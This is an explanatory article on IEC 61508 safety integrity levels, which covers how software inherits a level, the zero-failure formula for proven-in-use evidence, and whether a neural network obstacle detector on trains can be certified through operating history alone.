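# Safety integrity levels for software, and whether neural networks can meet them through operating history alone

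## How safety integrity levels are set and how software receives one

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade that limits how often a protective function may fail dangerously. The grades come from IEC 61508, a standard on the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published its seven parts in 1998 and 2000 and issued a second edition in 2010. The standard covers industry in general, except avionics and medical equipment. Railways, process plants, machine builders and car makers use their own adaptations of it. The standard defines four levels, from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4, each with a numerical limit on failure.

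A train might have a camera at the front and a neural network that checks every image for people, cars or fallen trees on the track, and applies the brakes if it detects any. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples, not from rules that a programmer wrote. A missed obstacle may kill someone, so the railway gives the function a safety integrity level (SIL), and the supplier has to show that the network is good enough for that level. Makers of ordinary software do this mainly by following prescribed development methods, such as written designs, code inspections and tests that exercise every branch of the program. Most of these methods are hard to apply to a trained network. After some years, though, the supplier may have a log of many thousands of hours on real trains without a missed obstacle. Whether such a log could replace the methods is disputed, and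 the answer depends on what a SIL requires.

### Safety functions and the two measures of failure

A safety function is an action that a system must perform to prevent or limit a particular hazard, such as venting a vessel before it bursts or stopping a train before it hits something. The safety integrity level (SIL) belongs to this function, which equipment and programs carry out, so a sales phrase like "a SIL 3 heat exchanger" makes no sense on its own.

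IEC 61508 measures failure in one of two ways, depending on how often a safety function is needed. If the function is needed no more than once a year, the standard uses the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function fails when it is needed. If the function is needed more often or operates continuously, the standard uses the dangerous failure rate, which is the expected number of dangerous failures per hour. Obstacle detection could fall into either category. It is a low-demand function on a fenced line where something blocks the track once in several years. On a tram in city traffic, it is needed many times a day, so the hourly measure applies.

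| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper hourly limit as an average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 years |

The hourly limits are ten thousand times smaller than the per-demand limits mostly because the units differ. A year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10,000. If a plant needs a function once a year and the function fails on one demand in 10,000, it fails about once in 10,000 years, or about once in 100 million hours. Both the per-demand figure and the hourly figure are the upper limits of SIL 4 in their columns. The two scales therefore agree at one demand a year, which is the boundary between the two modes of operation.

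IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of Part 1 for the coming third edition, sets the lowest failure target for any single system at 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour. According to a note in the draft, these limits are what complex systems can achieve at present, and simple ones may do better. If a hazard requires more protection than these limits allow, the plant needs a further safeguard of another kind, such as a mechanical relief valve.

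### Working out a level

Analysts begin with the risk without the safety function. Suppose pressure in a reactor vessel runs away once in ten years on average, and a safety function should then open a vent. If the vent stayed shut, one runaway in ten would kill somebody. Suppose also that the operator will tolerate a fatal accident from this hazard at a frequency of 2 in 100,000 a year.

Without protection, the frequency of fatal accidents is

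0.1 runaways a year × 0.1 = 0.01 a year.

The function has to bring this down to 0.00002 a year, so its probability of failure on demand may be at most

0.00002 ÷ 0.01 = 0.002,

or 2 failures in 1,000 demands. That lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, so the function needs SIL 2.

The vent must meet the limit of 2 failures in 1,000 demands, not just fall within the SIL 2 band. A vent that stuck on 8 demands in 1,000 would also be in SIL 2, but it would allow four times as many fatal accidents as the operator tolerates. The limit is also only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it. If three runaways in ten would kill someone, instead of one, the limit drops to about 0.7 in 1,000 and the function needs SIL 3. The IEC draft doesn't set a level for any particular function or prescribe how to determine one, so users must do this themselves. Engineers commonly use risk matrices, risk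 graphs or layers of protection analysis. The calculation above is a simple case of the last method.

### Random and systematic failure

When a vent valve fails because it has corroded, that is a random hardware failure, meaning one caused by physical wear or damage at an unpredictable time. Across thousands of similar valves, such failures occur at a fairly steady rate, and engineers can combine the rates for the valve, sensor and wiring to estimate how likely the whole function is to fail. Duplicating a part makes failure much less likely, because two valves seldom corrode shut at around the same time.

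A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or training, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Software does not wear out, so all its own failures are systematic. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016), a paper from the SLAC accelerator laboratory in California, opens with the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. Two identical units measured the rocket's attitude, one active and one on standby. In the active unit, software carried over from Ariane 4 tried to convert a number that was too large into a 16-bit integer, and the unit shut down. The standby unit gave no protection because it contained the same error and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The onboard computer then interpreted diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limit, and the rocket broke up 39 seconds after the start of the flight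 sequence.

A program that fails on the same input every time can still have a failure rate, in one sense. Nobody knows when the next input that makes it fail will arrive, so failures occur at irregular times. Their frequency depends on the input distribution, meaning how often each possible input or sequence of inputs occurs in use. For example, a program with a fault in its handling of heavy snow will have different failure rates in Norway and Spain.

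Standards bodies have been wary of estimating the probability that software will fail. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) collects some of their wording. According to MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, determining the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best and cannot be based on historical ...". DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance on software, warns more mildly that one cannot quantify the likelihood of a software error in the way one does for random hardware failures. Taken literally, the military wording would rule out the use of operating history. Many software reliability statisticians would disagree, although they attach strict conditions to any figure drawn from an operating record.

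### How software inherits a level

Analysts assign a SIL to a safety function, and the software that helps carry out the function inherits that SIL (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*). Software never carries out the function alone. For example, a program can calculate that a vent should open, but it needs a sensor to supply the pressure and an actuator to move the valve.

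The rest of the program also inherits the level unless engineers can show that it is separate from the relevant piece. Suppose the train's obstacle detector and passenger information screens run on one program, with no clear separation between them. The screens then have to meet the detector's SIL, so engineers have good reason to keep the two separate.

Ladkin and Littlewood argue that software receives a numerical reliability target along with its grade. In the vessel example, the function may fail on 2 demands in 1,000. If the pressure sensor accounts for 0.5 of those failures and the valve for 1, the software may fail on only 0.5 demands in 1,000. The software must therefore be four times as reliable as the function it serves, and anyone who claims that the function meets its target is implicitly claiming that the software is this reliable.

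IEC 61508 limits "software safety integrity" to failures in a dangerous mode, which matters to anyone who keeps a log of failures. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a sensor that reports a brief false spike in a reactor's temperature. The safety function should respond, but the software fails to. Nothing was wrong in the reactor, so no danger arose, and on a strict reading the failure would not count against the software safety integrity. But the software did fail to perform its safety function on a demand, and the result would have been the same with a real spike. Someone who counts only the incidents that came close to harm will therefore undercount the software's failures.

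### Methods in place of a measured rate

Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, does not require evidence that the software fails as rarely as its assigned level demands. It contains tables of development techniques, graded by how strongly the standard recommends them at each SIL, and developers select from these. A developer who leaves out a "highly recommended" technique has to record the reason. Ladkin and Littlewood call this arrangement an apparent oddity. They know of very few cases in which anyone has adequately demonstrated the software's derived reliability to an assessor, and they think such demonstrations should be routine.

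In the draft of the new Part 1, IEC writes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but that a developer who has met all the requirements may consider the function's target achieved. A team that builds the vessel's software by the SIL 2 methods and meets the standard's other requirements can therefore claim to meet the target of 2 in 1,000 without having measured how often the software fails.

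At SIL 1 the methods are ordinary good engineering practice. Carrone lists a standard quality system, a repeatable and documented development process, thorough verification and validation, a written record of decisions and results, and an independent assessment. According to Parts 3 and 7, programmers should also build the code from modules of limited size, check that each value is within its permitted range, respond in a predetermined way when it is not, and avoid jumps and ambiguous constructs. Much of this helps a second engineer read the program and predict what it will do.

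SIL 4 adds to the practices used at lower levels. Testers at any level try to run every branch of the program at least once, and on some projects at the higher levels, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. An undated lecture slide, *Safety Standards’ Recomendations*, records that IEC 1508, the draft forerunner of the standard, highly recommended formal proofs for SIL 4 modules. *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011) likewise describes formal methods as highly recommended for the most critical software.

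He also complains that the entry is too vague to mean much, since there are hundreds of formal methods. In his example, a summer intern uses a theorem prover to show that a design fulfils every requirement, so the developer has used formal methods. But the intern may have misread the requirements or checked a design that differs from the product's, and the compiler may still introduce an error. Part of the catalogue is also out of date. The University of Edinburgh's *IEC 61508 Techniques* (2024), a set of lecture slides, dates most of the design techniques in Part 7 to the twentieth century and notes that newer versions have revised or replaced every formal method on its list.

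Ladkin's broader objection is that the standard assesses the development process, although people care about the product, and nobody has reliably demonstrated a causal connection between the two. Carrone largely agrees. He says that methods are matched to levels through value judgements about what would support a reasonable claim, and that a team can follow the methods exactly and still miss the target. He still defends the arrangement because gaining high confidence in a failure rate through testing would take impracticably long. He considers rigorous development the best available substitute and says it does raise confidence in the software.

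Careful specification, review and testing help engineers find mistakes, but using the SIL 3 methods does not show that software will fail less than once in ten million hours. Engineers have agreed to associate the methods with that failure rate without measuring the connection. A supplier who offers operating history in place of the methods is therefore not replacing a proof of the failure rate. However, the methods give engineers a chance to find a mistake before the conditions that trigger it occur in service, which a record of good behaviour does not.

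Systematic capability is a grade from 1 to 4 for how well the methods used to develop a component guard against systematic failure. A function's SIL can be no higher than the lowest systematic capability among its components. A pressure function built with a capability 3 sensor and a capability 2 controller can be rated SIL 2 at most, however reliable the hardware is.

### Levels in aviation and in cars

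Aviation and the car industry have graded schemes of their own. Aviation uses design assurance levels, from A down to E, which state how rigorously developers must build software given the worst effect of its failure. The effects run from catastrophic, through hazardous, major and minor, to none. Cars have automotive safety integrity levels, A to D, under the standard ISO 26262, and here D is the strictest. Lohn sets these schemes side by side by approximate hourly failure rate:

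| Failures per hour, roughly | IEC 61508 | Aviation | Automotive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | – | A | – |
| 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | – | D |
| 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | B | B and C |
| 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | – | A |
| 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | C | – |
| 10⁻³ | – | D | – |
| above 10⁻³ | – | E | – |

The top row is aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours. The table is useful only for orders of magnitude, as Lohn warns. Other published comparisons match automotive level D with SIL 3 rather than SIL 4. Some match aviation's level D with SIL 1, although their rates in the table differ by a factor of a hundred. ISO 26262 contains no conversion.

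The schemes are hard to compare because they grade different things. A SIL is a target for the frequency of dangerous failure. An aviation level follows from the worst possible outcome, and for software it sets development objectives rather than a failure rate. The scale of harm also differs, since automotive level D covers at most something like a loaded passenger van, while aviation level A covers a full airliner.

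An automotive level is set by judging how severe the injury would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault matters, and how well the driver could control the outcome. When a fault could cause life-threatening injuries in a very common driving situation, the function is assigned level B in the table Lohn reproduces if drivers could simply control the outcome, C if they normally could, and D if control would be difficult or impossible. With no driver on board to control the outcome, a function at level B for such a fault moves to D. Lohn expects growing automation to raise the level of some systems for this reason.

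Railways have kept the SIL scheme in their own standards, so the obstacle detector on the train needs no translation.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. The input to the train's detector is an image, represented as a list of brightness values, one or more for each pixel. These values pass through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, sets any negative sums to zero and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for "obstacle", and the system brakes if that score exceeds a threshold.

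Before training, the weights and the score are arbitrary. To train the network, engineers collect images and have people label them as showing an obstacle or a clear track. A training program runs the network on these images, measures how far each score is from the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the errors on the training images are small. The engineers then measure the error on images they kept out of training, and usually freeze the weights before the network goes into service.

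The input space is the set of all inputs that the network could receive, and the network gives some score for each one. Even a modest camera, with one million pixels and 256 shades of grey, can produce 256 to the power of 1,000,000 possible images, a number with about 2.4 million digits. Nearly all of these are meaningless noise, but the images that could come from a real railway, in every combination of light, weather, season and objects on the track, still far outnumber any that engineers could collect.

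Ladkin describes the usual assessment of critical software as a chain of comparisons: the design against the requirements, the source code against the design, and the code on the processor against the source code. The chain works well for the braking logic around the detector's network. Lohn gives the example of conventional automatic braking in a car, where the designer decides in advance how the vehicle will respond to each radar and speed reading and writes those decisions into the program, so others can check them. The network has no such decisions to check. Engineers chose the number of layers, the training images and the training procedure, but not the response to a child in a grey coat at dusk, which no document describes. The source code is a short routine of multiplications and additions that would be nearly the same for a network that recognises handwriting. A reviewer can read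 all of it and learn almost nothing about how the detector responds to obstacles, and a test of a single image runs nearly every line. The detector's behaviour depends on the weights, and there may be millions of them. Researchers can sometimes work out what a group of weights contributes, but nobody wrote the weights to a design that a reviewer could compare them with.

According to Lohn, the designer of conventional software makes decisions before testing, while an AI system makes them during use, after certification is over. This is slightly imprecise for a network with frozen weights, because training fixes its response to every possible image, and it will give the same score for the same image each time. But nobody has seen more than a tiny sample of those responses. Because the responses are fixed, the network's mistakes are systematic failures, and every train that carries a copy of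 the network has the same ones.

The hourly targets give strange results when applied to single images. At ten images a second, the network processes 36,000 an hour. Lohn calculates that even aviation's level D, which allows one failure in a thousand hours, would require an accuracy of 0.99999997 if each wrong answer counted as a dangerous failure. By the same arithmetic, SIL 1 would allow fewer than three errors in ten billion images. This is too strict for the train, because a person on the track appears in many images in a row and the brakes can come on in time even if the network misses several of them. But dividing the error rate by the number of chances to detect the person would be too lenient, because successive images look alike and a network that misses one will often miss the next. It makes more sense to count failures per encounter with an obstacle. The SIL applies to the whole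 function that deals with the obstacle, including any other sensor or check that could catch a miss.

Lohn asks whether a neural network should be approved as software or as something closer to an operator, since society already approves operators whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Drivers, pilots and nuclear plant operators pass examinations, build up supervised hours and remain under observation afterwards. In 2020 he thought licensing AI this way was a promising line of study but not a near-term solution. Human operators differ from one another, which gives some assurance that a whole fleet will not fail in the same way. Copies of a network offer no such assurance, but engineers can test one copy in depth and the result holds for all of them.

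### The third edition of IEC 61508

As of late 2026, the second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still in force. IEC circulated committee drafts of the third edition for a vote in February 2025 and registered the final text of Part 3 on 1 June 2026. The catalogue entries for Parts 1 and 3 (both IEC, 2026) list the parts as still in development and give 13 November 2026 as the close of voting. The 61508 Association, the industry group that promotes the standard, lists publication as expected in early 2027 on its *Standards Development* page.

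The new text distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability a component has achieved. It also adds an entry on artificial intelligence to the scope of Part 1. IEC incorporates a 2016 technical specification on "proven in use" software into Part 3 and extends its requirements to the two highest grades of systematic capability. "Proven in use" is the standard's term for accepting an existing component on its operating history. The statistical annex on the same subject, in Part 7, has new wording, explanations and examples.

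## The case that operating history is enough

Suppose the supplier of the train's obstacle detector gives the assessor no account of how the network works, only a log showing its hours in service, the obstacles it met and no misses. Few published authors argue that such a log is enough for every SIL. Developers mostly make that claim directly to assessors. Assessors told Ladkin and Littlewood that a sizeable number of developers want to "put in the numbers" from operating experience and conclude that their software is good for SIL 2, 3 or 4. The better arguments come from engineers who agree that a network can be judged statistically, without examining how it works, but disagree about how much this method can show.

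### A closed box with a measurable failure rate

Analysts set a SIL by asking what happens if the control system gives a wrong output. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the system is a black box at this step, so a neural network gets its SIL by the same methods as any other controller. They allow that the rules for checking whether the network meets its SIL may differ. A supporter of operating history sees no need for different rules, because a SIL limits how often something fails, and an observer can count a network's failures from outside as easily as a relay's.

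Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, compare neural networks with ordinary software, whose developers usually claim a safety integrity level without calculating a failure probability. Measuring a network's error probability would provide evidence about the quantity that the level limits. Kaindl and Kramer think networks could one day have better safety arguments than conventional software has now, though they would measure error probabilities in controlled experiments rather than take them from service logs.

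Wiesbrock (2026) argues in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that a network's quality can only be judged statistically. If a test shows that a conventional program brakes too late, a programmer can find and correct the faulty line, but a network has no such line. One wrong answer in 10,000 may be acceptable for a network, so the test must measure its error rate over many cases, and those cases must occur in the same proportions as in use.

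Wiesbrock shows how measured accuracy depends on the mix of test cases, using a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both have worked carefully, but neither figure is right for Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs and the accuracy would be 90.7%. The best reason to prefer a record of real use to a laboratory test is that it already contains cases in their real proportions, so nobody has to work them out. Wiesbrock instead builds a probabilistic model of a railway's operational design domain (the stated conditions under which a system is meant to operate) and draws test cases from it.

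### The zero-failure formula

Let r be the dangerous failure rate, and suppose that it is constant. Divide T hours of operation into n short intervals. The chance of a failure in any one of them is about rT/n, so the chance of getting through all of them without a failure is

(1 − rT/n)ⁿ,

which approaches exp(−rT) as the intervals get shorter.

A system exactly at SIL 1's upper limit on failure rate has one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average. Its chance of running 100,000 hours without one is exp(−1), or 37%, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that a system meets SIL 1.

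For 95% confidence, the record has to be so long that a system at the limit would have only a 5% chance of producing it. Setting exp(−rT) to 0.05 gives

T = ln(20) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r.

For 99% confidence the numerator is ln(100), or about 4.6. The same reasoning works for a function that responds to separate demands. If it fails on a fraction p of them, its chance of handling n demands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the required number of demands without a failure is again about 3/p for 95% confidence or 4.6/p for 99%.

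Ladkin and Littlewood describe 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its failure-rate limit. The formula alone gives only the chance of a record this clean if the software were exactly at the limit. Converting that into the chance that the software meets the limit requires a prior belief about the failure rate, as in Bayesian methods.

The formula requires software failures to come at a constant average rate. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) gives the conditions under which they do. If each fault in the software is rarely triggered and the faults are independent, a theorem that Grigelionis published in 1963 shows that the combined failures approach a Poisson process, which has a constant average rate and in which past failures don't affect future ones. The software and the mix of inputs must also stay the same. These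 conditions don't depend on how the program was made, so in principle the argument covers a neural network with frozen weights. Independence is the doubtful condition, because a detector that misses one snow-covered obstacle may well miss the next.

### Two conventions, a factor of ten apart

Each SIL is a band that spans a factor of ten, so the number of hours needed depends on which end one takes as the limit. The table gives the figure for 95% confidence first, then the figure for 99% in brackets.

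| Level | Hours, lenient end | Hours, strict end | Demands, lenient end | Demands, strict end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300,000 (460,000) | 3 million (4.6 million) | 30 (46) | 300 (460) |
| SIL 2 | 3 million (4.6 million) | 30 million (46 million) | 300 (460) | 3,000 (4,600) |
| SIL 3 | 30 million (46 million) | 300 million (460 million) | 3,000 (4,600) | 30,000 (46,000) |
| SIL 4 | 300 million (460 million) | 3 billion (4.6 billion) | 30,000 (46,000) | 300,000 (460,000) |

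Ladkin and Littlewood use the lenient end, which is the highest failure rate that still falls within the level. IEC 61508's own table uses the strict end, as an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices explains in an undated blog post, *The Math Behind Proven in Use*. (The post gives 30,000 demands for SIL 2 at 95%, but dividing 30 million hours by 10,000, as its method requires, gives 3,000.) The engineer suggests the table does so because a component is only part of a safety function and should account for only a tenth of the failure rate allowed for the whole function.

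Braband and Schäbe give 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. These figures can't both be right under one convention, because they differ by a factor of 100, while the limits for SIL 1 and SIL 4 differ by a factor of 1,000 at either end of the bands. The SIL 1 figure corresponds to the strict end of its band and the SIL 4 figure to the lenient end. In their 2015 paper, they gave 300,000 hours for SIL 1, which is consistent with 300 million for SIL 4.

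When an analysis has produced an exact target, it makes more sense to use that than either end of the SIL band. Analog Devices gives the example of a function that is allowed to fail 5.3 times in ten million hours. This target is in the SIL 2 band and takes about 5.7 million clean hours to support, while the two ends of the band take 3 million and 30 million. An exact target can also require more evidence than either end of the band. In the pressure vessel example, the whole function needed SIL 2, but the sensor and valve used up part of the failure allowance, so the software could fail on only 0.5 demands in 1,000. Supporting that takes 6,000 clean demands at 95% confidence, twice the strict SIL 2 figure.

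### One failure in the record, and 70% confidence

The formula so far assumes a spotless log. With one failure in the log, the question becomes how likely a system at the limit is to fail at most once. That chance is exp(−rT) × (1 + rT), and it falls to 5% when rT is about 4.74. One failure therefore raises the requirement for SIL 1, at the lenient end, from 300,000 hours to about 474,000. Two failures raise it to about 630,000. Engineers usually read these numbers from a table of the chi-squared distribution, with

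T = χ² ÷ 2r,

where χ² is the tabulated value for the chosen confidence and 2f + 2 degrees of freedom, and f is the number of failures.

The assessor should set the test plan before the log begins. Suppose a supplier aims for 3/r hours without a failure, has one failure, and then decides to extend the log to 4.74/r hours. A system whose true failure rate is exactly r now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

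Deciding what to do about the failure is harder. According to Analog Devices, some engineers find any systematic failure unacceptable and would correct the cause and restart the count of operating hours from zero. Correcting a neural network normally means retraining it, which can change its response to every image. The old hours then no longer describe the new network, and the supplier can keep them only by leaving the known mistake in place.

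The car standard ISO 26262 has its own proven-in-use rule. According to Analog Devices, it uses the same formula but needs only 70% confidence, which reduces the 3 in the numerator to 1.2. For a limit of one failure in ten million hours, a car component needs about 12 million failure-free hours, compared with 30 million in the IEC table. Even with one recorded failure, it would need only about 24 million. The lower confidence level means that a component exactly at the limit has a 30% chance of passing, compared with 5% under the IEC figure. ISO 26262 also applies the result to random and systematic failures together, whereas IEC 61508 uses it to show that systematic failures are rare enough.

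### Proven in use under IEC 61508

A component normally enters a safety system by route 1S, which means that its maker followed all the applicable requirements of IEC 61508. Route 2S is for hardware or software that was not developed this way but has a long record of safe operation. The applicant has to analyse every difference between the old and new operating environments and show what effect each could have.

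The statistics are in Annex D of Part 7, which the IEC contents list describes as "informative", meaning it gives guidance and sets no requirements. The annex applies only to "pre-developed software". *Determining Software Safety*, a short guide from the certification company exida, quotes it as offering "initial guidelines" for use "only by those who are competent in statistical analysis". Ladkin and Littlewood think that the annex offers such people less than a basic statistics course would, and that some of it is misleading.

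Kaindl and Kramer give the example that, under the annex, a developer who built a program to SIL 1 could use its record to show that it also fits SIL 2, provided that the software has not changed at all. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, read the conditions the same way and add that the microprocessor must also be the same model and that the records must cover a long period, such as a year or more.

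Keeping the records is hard. Schäbe and Braband require a log of every failure, the time each unit was in use, any period when it was out of service, and the date it was withdrawn. Failures must also be observable. Analog Devices lists some ways a record can go wrong: units counted as sold may be sitting in a store as spares, operators don't report minor failures, and a backup can hide a failure completely. On the train, a driver who sees a fallen tree and brakes before the network has to respond may hide a miss in the same way. Someone would have to review the video afterwards to find out whether the network had seen the tree.

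Proven-in-use rules do not always follow from the formula. Schäbe and Braband quote the 2003 edition of EN 50129, a railway signalling standard, which recommends a million hours of operation over at least two years for SIL 3 and SIL 4, together with a safety analysis and detailed records of even minor changes. The standard doesn't explain the number. A million hours without failure supports, at 95% confidence, a limit of 3 failures per million hours, which is within SIL 1. Supporting even the least strict SIL 3 limit would require 30 times as many hours. The railway rule is defensible only if the hours supplement other evidence.

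The formula is much stricter than the informal trust engineers have sometimes placed in old software. Schäbe and Braband apply it to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. They estimate that the machines had accumulated about 50,000 hours of operation by the day before the first incident, a sixth of what SIL 1 would require. Even this estimate looks high, since it appears to count an hour for every treatment at 20 treatments a day. The software that Ariane 5 reused from Ariane 4 had even less operating history, at most 116 missions of about an hour each, so an assessor who applied the formula would have rejected a claim based on operating history in both cases.

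### Charging a network's errors to the random-failure budget

IEC 61508 divides failures into hardware failures, which engineers calculate, and systematic failures, which good methods should prevent. A neural network fits this division badly because its developers expect it to be wrong some of the time. Braband and Schäbe propose treating the network as a statistical model, like a straight line fitted to points on a graph but much more complicated. The model's error probability can be estimated, and they would subtract it from the function's allowance for random dangerous failures and leave the rest for the hardware.

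Their worked example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. At SIL 1 the function may fail on one demand in ten. They give half of this, 0.05, to the hardware and half to the classifier. The classifier's half has to cover two things: the chance α of a dangerous misclassification, and the chance γ that the true value of a parameter lies outside the confidence limits calculated from the training sample. Two parameters matter, so the sum is

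α + 2γ = 0.025 + 2 × 0.0125 = 0.05.

Even with one measurement and an assumed bell curve for each group, they find the mathematics complicated. A camera image has a million or more measurements, and nobody knows how they are distributed in each group.

The standard may not permit this accounting. A table in Part 3 lists artificial intelligence for fault correction as not recommended for SIL 2 to SIL 4. Braband and Schäbe take this to mean systems that reconfigure a controller after a fault, not a network that does the controller's ordinary work. Morikawa and Matsubara, however, believe that current standards forbid, or nearly forbid, any design with an explicit probability of missing its safety requirements.

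The proposal at least allows for a network's mistakes and requires someone to state how many it makes. But these mistakes are systematic failures even if an engineer classifies them as random, so a second copy of the network would not catch them.

Braband and Schäbe concluded that operating history could not replace an assessor's analysis of the model, because in practice it is hard to accumulate enough failure-free hours. An operator with 100 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would reach the 300,000 hours for SIL 1 in about seven months. The 3 million hours they give for SIL 1 would take six years, and the 300 million for SIL 4 would take 600 years. They therefore want the assessor to examine the model, unless a simple conventional system checks all the network's dangerous decisions.

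Morikawa and Matsubara reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They score five approaches to learned components for cost and difficulty, with lower scores better. Proven in use ties for the best score, 5, with direct measurement of the dangerous failure rate, while redundant networks score worst, at 11. Proven in use scores well because it needs no extra hardware and little work beyond keeping records. However, it gets the worst possible mark for retraining, which it does not allow, so a supplier who improves its network every few months would never complete the operating record. Morikawa and Matsubara end up preferring other approaches.

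### Where a small record is enough

The case for operating history is strongest when a function is rarely needed and has a modest target. The table gives 30 to 300 successful demands for SIL 1 and 300 to 3,000 for SIL 2. If each train on a fenced line meets one obstacle a year, a fleet of 300 trains would meet 300 in a year, which is enough for SIL 1 by the strict convention or SIL 2 by the lenient one. The operator could also put dummies, branches and wrecked cars on a test track and collect 300 trials within weeks. These would be tests rather than operating history, but the same arithmetic applies if the obstacles, weather and light are typical of the line.

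The advantage disappears when demands are frequent. Morikawa and Matsubara take from a technical specification for safety sensors the rule that the share of correct responses must exceed

1 − L/D,

where L is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of demands per hour. A tram in city traffic might have to react to something on the track ten times an hour. At the lenient end of SIL 1, L is one in 100,000, so the detector may miss one encounter in a million. To support this at 95% confidence takes three million encounters without a miss, which at ten an hour is again 300,000 hours. The fenced line could reach the same level with 30.

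A published aviation requirement lies between these cases. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes a network that must detect a certain sign while an aircraft taxis, and sets the limit at fewer than 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. The network receives several images of the sign and must recognise it in a minimum number of them before the system confirms a detection. By the zero-failure formula, about 15,000 taxi operations without a miss would support this limit at 95% confidence. If airlines recorded 200 such operations a day, they would reach that number in 75 days.

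### Certificates from statistical testing

Some recent proposals still treat the network as a black box but replace years of service with laboratory sampling. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) is the most ambitious. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances (such as glare, scratches on the lens or sensor noise) that the network must withstand, ε. Then the developer uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper bound on the network's failure probability. The network passes if the bound is no higher than δ.

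RoMA makes many slightly disturbed copies of one image, runs the network on each, and records the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be made to by a standard transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer's score would exceed a set threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a sample of images from one category, such as pedestrians, and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound how far this average is likely to be from the true average for the category.

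The certificate covers only disturbances within the stated range. Levy and Perl say that it doesn't cover inputs of a new kind, and that the sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. gRoMA also begins with images that the network already classifies correctly, so a pedestrian the network misses in a clean image doesn't count toward the score.

The paper's case study is a car's automatic emergency brake, with a target of one failure in a billion hours. It gives no measured results for the brake, and it says the necessary sample size can be calculated in advance but doesn't calculate it. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images for a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, which would take roughly 73,000 years at a million images a second. The zero-failure formula requires 4.6 billion clean trials for the same limit, so here the certificate needs far more trials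 than the operating record it would replace. The target is also a rate per hour, whereas the tools measure a probability per image, and the paper doesn't show how to convert one into the other.

As evidence that the method works, Levy and Perl cite a test on small neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, in which RoMA's estimates came within 1% of exact calculations. If that means one percentage point, the error is ten million times the braking target. The tools may be useful for much looser limits. Levy helped develop both tools, so he has an interest in their adoption.

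Commercial certifiers are moving in the same direction. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has announced a partnership with QuantPi, whose platform tests AI systems without access to their parameters or training data and reports the results with confidence limits. TÜV SÜD would accept these results as evidence when it assesses machines under European rules, at first mainly robots and other AI that acts in the physical world. The press release presents statistical evidence as an improvement on ordinary benchmark scores, but it gives no failure rate, SIL or number of tests. Both companies have a commercial interest in this approach, since QuantPi sells the testing and TÜV SÜD the certification.

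## The case that operating history cannot reach the highest levels

Two papers from 1993 set out the main argument against relying on an operating record for the most critical software. Littlewood and Strigini, at City University in London, argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that nobody could show that complex software met the strictest reliability targets then in use. Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, reached much the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Both pairs accepted that software in use has a failure rate, but argued that no practical amount of running can show that the rate is as low as one failure in a billion hours, which is what civil aviation requires of some equipment.

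### Where the billion hours come from

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance on airliner systems, applies the target to "failure conditions". These are states of the aircraft that result from one or more failures, such as a total loss of pitch control. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill many people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. A catastrophic failure condition must have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, and no single failure may cause it.

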